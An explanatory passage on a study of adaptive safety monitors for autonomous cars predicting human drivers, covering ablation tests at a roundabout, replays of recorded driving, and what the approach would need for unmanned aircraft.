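Two further tests at the roundabout each removed one part of the method. Without the check on the model's fit, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions because it kept relying on a wrong prediction. With the check but without the game, the monitor intervened about as often as the worst-case version, even when the driver was cooperating. This supports using a strategic model to avoid needless caution and a separate check of its fit to maintain safety.

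Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between real drivers, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The adaptive monitor flagged fewer interactions as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did, but it still flagged some ordinary human driving. Because the recorded drivers could not react to a monitor's interventions, this part of the study measured how cautious the monitors were, not how many collisions they would prevent.

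An aircraft would need to become cautious much earlier than a car. Two seconds is less time than TCAS allows a pilot just to start responding. In 15 seconds, an aircraft that can climb or descend at 2,500 feet per minute can reach any height within about 625 feet of its present one, ignoring the time it needs to accelerate. If two such aircraft start at the same height, neither can guarantee a miss by climbing or descending, because the other could follow. An unmanned aircraft that discovers with only 15 seconds left that the pilot fits no level may have no safe vertical manoeuvre, so it must start its detour sooner or be able to turn as well.
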